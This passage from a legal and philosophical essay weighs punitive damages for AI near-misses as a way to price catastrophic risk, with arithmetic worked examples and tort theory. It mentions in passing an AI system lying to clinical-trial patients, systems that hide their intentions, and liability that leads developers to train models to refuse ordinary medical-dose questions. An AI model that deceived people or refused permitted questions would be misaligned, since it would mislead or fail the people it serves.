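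Ramakrishnan believes negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to go beyond the basic programme, but with that programme the developer expects to lose at most 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. It would not spend another $190 million to avoid that loss, even if a jury were certain to clear it afterwards. It might spend another $40 million on the advanced programme, but only if it thought a jury more than 60% likely to accept that as reasonable care, and a jury that compared the costs with the harm should not accept it.

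If the chance of a near-miss were 10% under every programme and the formula used expected harm, the awards would be $20 billion, $10 billion and $2 billion. The developer could pay only the last in full, so it would expect to lose $500 million under either of the weaker programmes and $200 million under the comprehensive one. Including the cost of the programmes, the comprehensive one would also be the cheapest for the developer.

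He also points to the role of a company's lawyers, which the arithmetic leaves out. Under negligence, they can tell the company's leaders that following good practice may save it from ruin. They can't make that argument under strict liability, and the decision may pass to businesspeople and programmers who think less about such risks. A legislature could preserve the lawyers' argument by applying negligence to the disaster itself and strict liability only to near-misses.

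### The noisy signal

Trout doubts that punitive damages for a related injury would make developers more careful, because he expects them to send a "very oblique and noisy signal". An award is noisy if juries' errors make it unpredictable, and oblique if the developer can't tell from it what to fix.

Weil responds to the concern about noise by arguing that developers respond to the average award. For example, a developer that could pay the full $81 billion and has a 10% chance of a near-miss would expect to pay $8.1 billion. A safety project that halved the chance of extinction would save it $4 billion on average. Better lawyers who won one case in five outright would save it about $1.6 billion. Random errors in awards would change neither figure if they cancelled out, so the safety project would still be worth more than the lawyers. If the developer bought both, the lawyers would reduce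 the value of the safety project by a fifth, to $3.2 billion.

Trout's suspicion that lawyers would be the safer investment is right if awards barely change with risk, as some of the jury experiments suggest. If halving the chance of extinction lowered the average award by only 10%, the safety project would save $810 million, about half as much as the lawyers would.

Trout worries that punitive damages are indirect, because an award over patients' side effects does not show a developer which flaw might cause a disaster. The survey he proposes would ask experts about particular disasters before any training run. A special verdict would make an award more like the survey, because jurors would write down which disasters they had based the damages on and how likely each had been. In Weil's view, the developer needs a reason to use what it already knows about making its system safer, rather than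 a court's explanation of how to do so.

How well a noisy price works also depends on how many cases there are to learn from. Karpoff and Lott found that share prices fell less on news of a suit in industries that faced such suits often. They took this as a sign that investors had already allowed for the risk. Investors in AI companies would have few near-miss verdicts to go on, perhaps none for years, and the first would probably surprise them.

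Weil allows that a winner-take-all race between laboratories could distort their decisions in ways that charging for risk would not fully correct. A developer that expects the winner to take most of a market worth trillions might think $8.1 billion worth paying to stay in the race, even if juries had calculated the figure accurately.

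## Judging whether it is fair to punish a risk

An award that made every developer more careful could still be unfair to the one that had to pay it. Suppose the developer in the worked example tested its system honestly and followed good practice before releasing it. The system injures some people, and the developer pays them the $50 million they lost. A court then orders the developer to pay another $81 billion for deaths that did not happen. One plaintiff, already paid $2 million for her losses, collects $3.24 billion of that award. A rival that took the same risk and had no accident pays nothing, and the developer gets no credit for the diseases its system has helped to treat.

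That complaint contains five objections, which need different answers:

- The developer did nothing that deserves punishment.
- Nobody suffered the larger harm, so it has no victim.
- The sum is out of proportion to the developer's conduct and depends on luck.
- The plaintiff has no claim to the money.
- The developer pays for the risks it imposes on strangers but earns nothing for the benefits it gives them.

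### Harm that did not happen

Courts often punish people for harm that did not happen. Weil's example on AXRP was attempted murder, which brings a longer sentence than a beating that causes the same injuries. But attempted murder requires an intent to kill, which the AI developer did not have.

Reckless endangerment is a closer match. In New York, recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious physical injury is a misdemeanour, and creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life is a felony, even if nobody is hurt. In both cases, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk, which Weil's plaintiffs would not have to do.

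Some penalties require neither an injury nor a guilty mind. A driver can get a speeding ticket on an empty road even if they didn't notice the speed limit. US workplace inspectors can fine an employer for an unguarded machine before it injures anyone, although the maximum for a serious violation was only $16,550 in 2025.

Unrealised harm is therefore an ordinary ground for punishment. Weil's award is unusual because it combines a huge sum with no requirement of fault. Elsewhere, the law mostly reserves severe punishment for people who knew what they were risking and gives others small fines. The first objection fails against a developer that ignored its own warnings, but it still has some force against a careful one.

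Whether it is unfair to punish a careful developer depends on what "careful" means. Weil told AXRP that a court hearing a negligence claim over a car accident asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether she needed such a heavy car. A developer could take every usual precaution with a system it should never have released. If the release risked $81 billion of harm to strangers for benefits worth $50 billion, the developer did something wrong, even though a negligence suit might not cover it. But Weil's rule would charge the same $81 billion if the benefits were worth $200 billion, when the release might be justified.

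### Whether risk is itself a harm

Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a danger that passes harms or wrongs her. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in not facing danger, so a risk harms them even if nothing comes of it. Stephen Perry held that a risk that never materialises leaves a person no worse off. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that the wrong lies in lost freedom. If someone hides a trap on one of two paths, a walker loses a safe option even if she takes the other path.

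None of these views supports the award as Weil designed it. If Finkelstein is right, the release harmed about 8 billion people, and the plaintiff's share of that harm was $10.13. If Perry is right, the release harmed only the people it injured. Oberdiek's account fits extinction well, since nobody could avoid it by taking another path, but under it everyone alive has the same complaint as the plaintiff.

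The size of the risk to each person also matters. A one-in-a-million chance of death is roughly what a driver accepts on a trip of a few hundred miles. George Fletcher explained in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) why people may tolerate one such risk and resent another. Drivers endanger each other about equally, but a pilot endangers the people on the ground, who do not endanger him. An AI developer is more like the pilot, because most of the risk falls on third parties "who have no choice in the matter", as Weil puts it.

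Fletcher used this idea to justify compensating victims without proof of fault. It is a good argument for making the developer pay the $50 million under strict liability. It gives much less support for the $81 billion, because he was writing about people the risk had injured.

### Other people's complaints

Theories close to existing tort law are the hardest to reconcile with punitive damages for risk. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, who developed civil recourse theory, think tort law exists to let the victim of a legal wrong demand redress from the person who wronged her, and that she can sue only over the wrong to herself.

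In the New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helping a passenger onto a moving train knocked a package out of his arms. The package contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected her claim because any carelessness towards the man with the package was not a wrong to her. A near-miss plaintiff can prove a $2 million wrong to herself, but she relies on the danger to everyone else for the rest of her award. The *Palsgraf* court split four to three, and Weil's approach is closer to Judge William Andrews's dissent, which argued that everyone owes society a duty to avoid unnecessary danger.

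Civil recourse theory does allow punitive damages, but Sebok (2007) argues in *Punitive Damages: From Myth to Theory* that their purpose is to redress an insult to the victim's dignity. American courts first awarded them against people who had violated another person's rights with contempt. Sebok calls the modern practice a stylised form of revenge, in which the victim decides whether to seek punishment and the state controls how much she gets.

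Under this theory, most near-miss plaintiffs would receive only compensation. In Weil's clinical trial example, the AI system lied to the patients, but a company that knew nothing about it showed them no contempt. Sebok also warns that evidence about a defendant's other potential victims could mislead jurors into basing the award on the risk to those people, as Weil's formula would require. But Sebok doesn't support the single-digit limit either, because he thinks the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages has no moral significance of its own.

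These are strong objections to letting one woman collect for a risk to humanity, but they do not show that the developer should keep the money. If a state sued over the danger to its residents, nobody would be relying on someone else's claim.

### Two developers, one accident

In 1976, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the problem of moral luck its modern form. Nagel's example was a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. People will blame him far more if he kills someone than if he is lucky and nobody is there, although his driving is the same in both cases. Nagel thought this conflicted with another belief most people hold, that blame should depend only on what a person controls, and he saw no easy way to give up either.

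Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that a bystander does not, and may feel that he should do something to make up for the death. Most people would think less of him if he didn't. This supports compensation without fault, but few people would say he also deserved punishment.

Weil's award reduces the role of luck in one respect, because a developer whose accident happened to stay small pays for the damage it risked as well as the damage it did. But the award adds a new inequality, because a developer that took the same risk and had no accident pays nothing.

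Ordinary tort law already tolerates this kind of inequality. In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995), Jeremy Waldron describes two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who are equally distracted for a moment. Fate hits a motorcyclist and owes $5 million, while Fortune hits no one and owes nothing. Waldron thought this was hard to defend. The usual defence is that the motorcyclist needs the money and Fate is the one who hurt him. That defence does not work for the $81 billion, which compensates nobody's injury.

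David Lewis offered a different defence in *The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). He considered two men who each try to shoot an enemy. One kills his target and the other misses, and the law punishes the killer much more severely, although both are equally wicked. Lewis then imagined an open lottery, in which anyone who tries to kill must draw lots and faces the full punishment only if he loses. His chance of losing equals the risk he imposed on his victim. Lewis suggested that the existing practice is a disguised version of this lottery, with the shot serving as the draw. Both men run the same risk of the severe punishment, even though only one receives it. Lewis concluded only that the practice was harder to condemn than it first appeared, not that it was just.

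Punishing near-misses could also work like a lottery. Suppose two developers each imposed $81 billion of expected harm and had a 10% chance of a near-miss, but only one had a near-miss. That developer would owe $81 billion if the formula used actual compensable harm, or $810 billion if it used expected harm. The other would owe nothing.

Basing damages on expected harm makes the lottery fair beforehand, since each developer can expect to pay for the risk it imposes. Basing them on actual harm is easier to defend afterwards, because the unlucky developer never pays more than the value of its own risk. Under expected harm, that developer pays ten times as much and could fairly object that nine-tenths of the bill covers outcomes in which it would have escaped paying.

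Punitive damages for near-misses also track danger less reliably than Lewis's lottery, in which a more dangerous shot is more likely to be punished. An AI system that is good at hiding its intentions may cause fewer near-misses than an equally dangerous but clumsier one, so its developer would be less likely to pay. Basing awards on expected harm would correct for this only if developers could pay the larger awards that rarer near-misses would require.

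Insurance would make punitive damages much fairer. If two developers posing the same risk had to insure against the award, they would pay the same premium whether or not they had an accident. Cristian Trout's proposed fee on training runs would have the same effect. But private insurers could cover only a fraction of an $81 billion award, so luck would still decide who paid most of it.

### Whether the award is still a punishment

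The formula works badly as a measure of blame. Suppose one developer tests its system carefully, consults outsiders and releases it with a 1-in-1-million chance of causing extinction. Another secretly removes a safeguard from a weaker system to save money, leaving a 1-in-100-million chance. For extinction risk, the careful developer would owe $80 billion and the dishonest one $800 million. Anyone who thinks punishment should fit the wrongdoing would want the dishonest developer to owe more.

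Weil can answer that the award is meant as a price and is exactly proportionate to the risk. On that view, the lack of malice matters only to people who see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval. He acknowledged to AXRP that many people do see them that way, and that punishing a blameless defendant "doesn't sit right with some people".

In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished punishments, which express condemnation, from mere penalties such as parking tickets. Without a finding of fault, a court has no basis for condemning the developer, so the award would be a penalty. Calling it "punitive damages" would then be unfair in itself, because customers and newspapers would treat the developer as a wrongdoer.

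Several scholars would use separate awards for the separate purposes. Markel, in *How Should Punitive Damages Work?* (2009), divides punitive damages into three kinds:

- Retributive damages punish wrongdoing on the public's behalf.
- Aggravated damages repair the insult to the victim.
- Deterrence damages make the defendant bear the costs it imposes on others.

He thinks the theories of Zipursky, Sebok and Thomas Colby explain how damages vindicate the victim, which is the purpose of his category of aggravated damages. Weil's award belongs with deterrence damages. Guido Calabresi had already argued for similar damages as a judge in *Ciraolo v. City of New York* (2000), a case about unlawful strip searches. He wanted courts to award extra damages for the harm to society without calling them punishment.

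Separating the awards would solve the problem of the two developers. The careful one would pay $80 billion as a charge for risk, with no finding of wrongdoing. The dishonest one would pay $800 million on the same basis and could also owe retributive damages for removing the safeguard. Markel would give defendants more protection against the retributive part. He thinks protections should increase with the severity of the sanction, falling somewhere between those in an ordinary lawsuit and those in a prosecution for a modest criminal fine. An $81 billion charge is hard to fit into that scheme, because the charge for risk has weaker protections but could be large enough to destroy the company.

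Treating the award as a price invites the opposite complaint, that it is too lenient. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the economist Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction for doing something forbidden. If nobody should gamble with human extinction for profit, a rich company should not be able to buy the right to do it. Some evidence also suggests that a price can weaken a sense of obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) that parents at Israeli day-care centres collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a small fine. The sums in a near-miss case would be large, so this is only a reason for caution. A ban would suit risks that nobody should take at any price better than Weil's award would.

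### The windfall

The plaintiff's claim to the money is the weakest part of the proposal, and it is weak even in ordinary punitive damages cases. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* begins with a hotel guest who pointed a gun at an employee, Mohammed Saeed, made him kneel and held him hostage. A Texas court upheld $1 million in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. Almost everyone would think the guest should pay, but neither punishing him nor deterring others explains why Saeed, rather than the public, should receive the $2 million. This question puzzled Edward George Ryan, chief justice of Wisconsin's highest court, as early as 1877.

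One possible answer is that the extra money rewards plaintiffs for bringing lawsuits that benefit everyone. The article objects that this would not explain why only an injured person can collect, since other laws pay bounties to people who have suffered no injury. It argues instead that victims of ill will should be able to come out better off than before, at the wrongdoer's expense. That would justify Saeed's $2 million, but not extra money for a patient injured by a careful company's system, because she has not suffered ill will.

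The windfall in a near-miss case would also be much larger. Because the formula multiplies the plaintiff's loss by 1,620, an extra $1,000 medical bill would add about $1.6 million to her award, giving her a strong reason to exaggerate. The formula would also treat similar victims very differently. In the clinical trial, each patient receives $20.1 million for $100,000 of harm, while a patient who suffered the same side effects because a human recruiter lied might receive only $100,000.

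This objection is the easiest to meet. *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages* proposes letting plaintiffs keep damages awarded as retribution and giving the public those awarded for deterrence. Under that approach, nearly all of the $81 billion would go to the public, perhaps through the AI safety fund that Weil has suggested. He told AXRP that punitive damages are "not about compensation".

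Diverting punitive damages away from the plaintiff removes the windfall but does not address a developer's objection that it should not have had to pay. It also makes the award look more like a fine, which strengthens the case for criminal-style safeguards.

### No credit for benefits to strangers

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability is lopsided because it makes developers bear all the costs of their activity even though they cannot collect all of its benefits. Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 billion and bring the public another $60 billion in benefits that nobody pays for, such as faster medical research. The $110 billion total exceeds the $81 billion of expected harm, so society should want the release. But a developer that expected to pay the full $81 billion would cancel it to avoid a $31 billion loss.

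Weil replies that the government should pay for the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits and prizes. In this example, a subsidy of a little over $31 billion would be enough. He sees no reason to give companies a hidden, badly targeted subsidy by letting them impose risks on strangers. An English judge argued similarly in an 1880 case about damage from a steam engine, which Ramakrishnan cites. The judge wrote that a dangerous machine that could not earn enough to pay for the harm it did was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed".

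Ramakrishnan replies that general subsidies would not change how a developer designs its model. If the developer is liable whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse questions about those doses, however large its grants are. Only a subsidy for answering such questions would help, and he doubts the government could administer one.

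This is a good argument against strict liability for everyday injuries but a weaker one against catastrophe-scaled awards. The precautions that would prevent a medicine overdose have almost no effect on the risk of extinction, so under Weil's stricter test an overdose case would bring little or no extra payment. The award mostly affects larger decisions, such as how long to test a system or whether to release it, and a grant could plausibly balance its effect on those.

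The case is harder when the benefit is itself a reduction in catastrophic risk. Ramakrishnan suggests that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might help defenders more than attackers. Suppose a release creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and removes a two-in-a-million chance from other sources. After a near-miss, Weil's formula would charge the developer $80 billion for a decision that lowered the overall risk of extinction.

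The philosopher Seana Shiffrin's work suggests how to treat this case differently from one involving ordinary benefits. In a 1999 article, she imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to islanders and breaks one man's arm. The injured man may be glad to have the gold, but the donor still owes him an apology and compensation, because nobody may injure people without their consent just to enrich them. Shiffrin thought that injuring someone to save him from a worse injury was easier to justify. By the same reasoning, cheaper software would not excuse a risk of extinction, but a greater reduction in that risk might.

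Tort law already has a similar rule. Under section 920 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a court can reduce damages if the defendant's wrong also benefited the same interest it harmed. A near-miss statute could apply that rule by charging developers only for the net increase in uninsurable risk, which would be zero in this example. The developer would have to prove the reduction in risk, because otherwise any company could claim that its system had made the world safer. Even then, the jury would need a second estimate as uncertain as the first, and an error of one in a million in either estimate would change the award by $80 billion.
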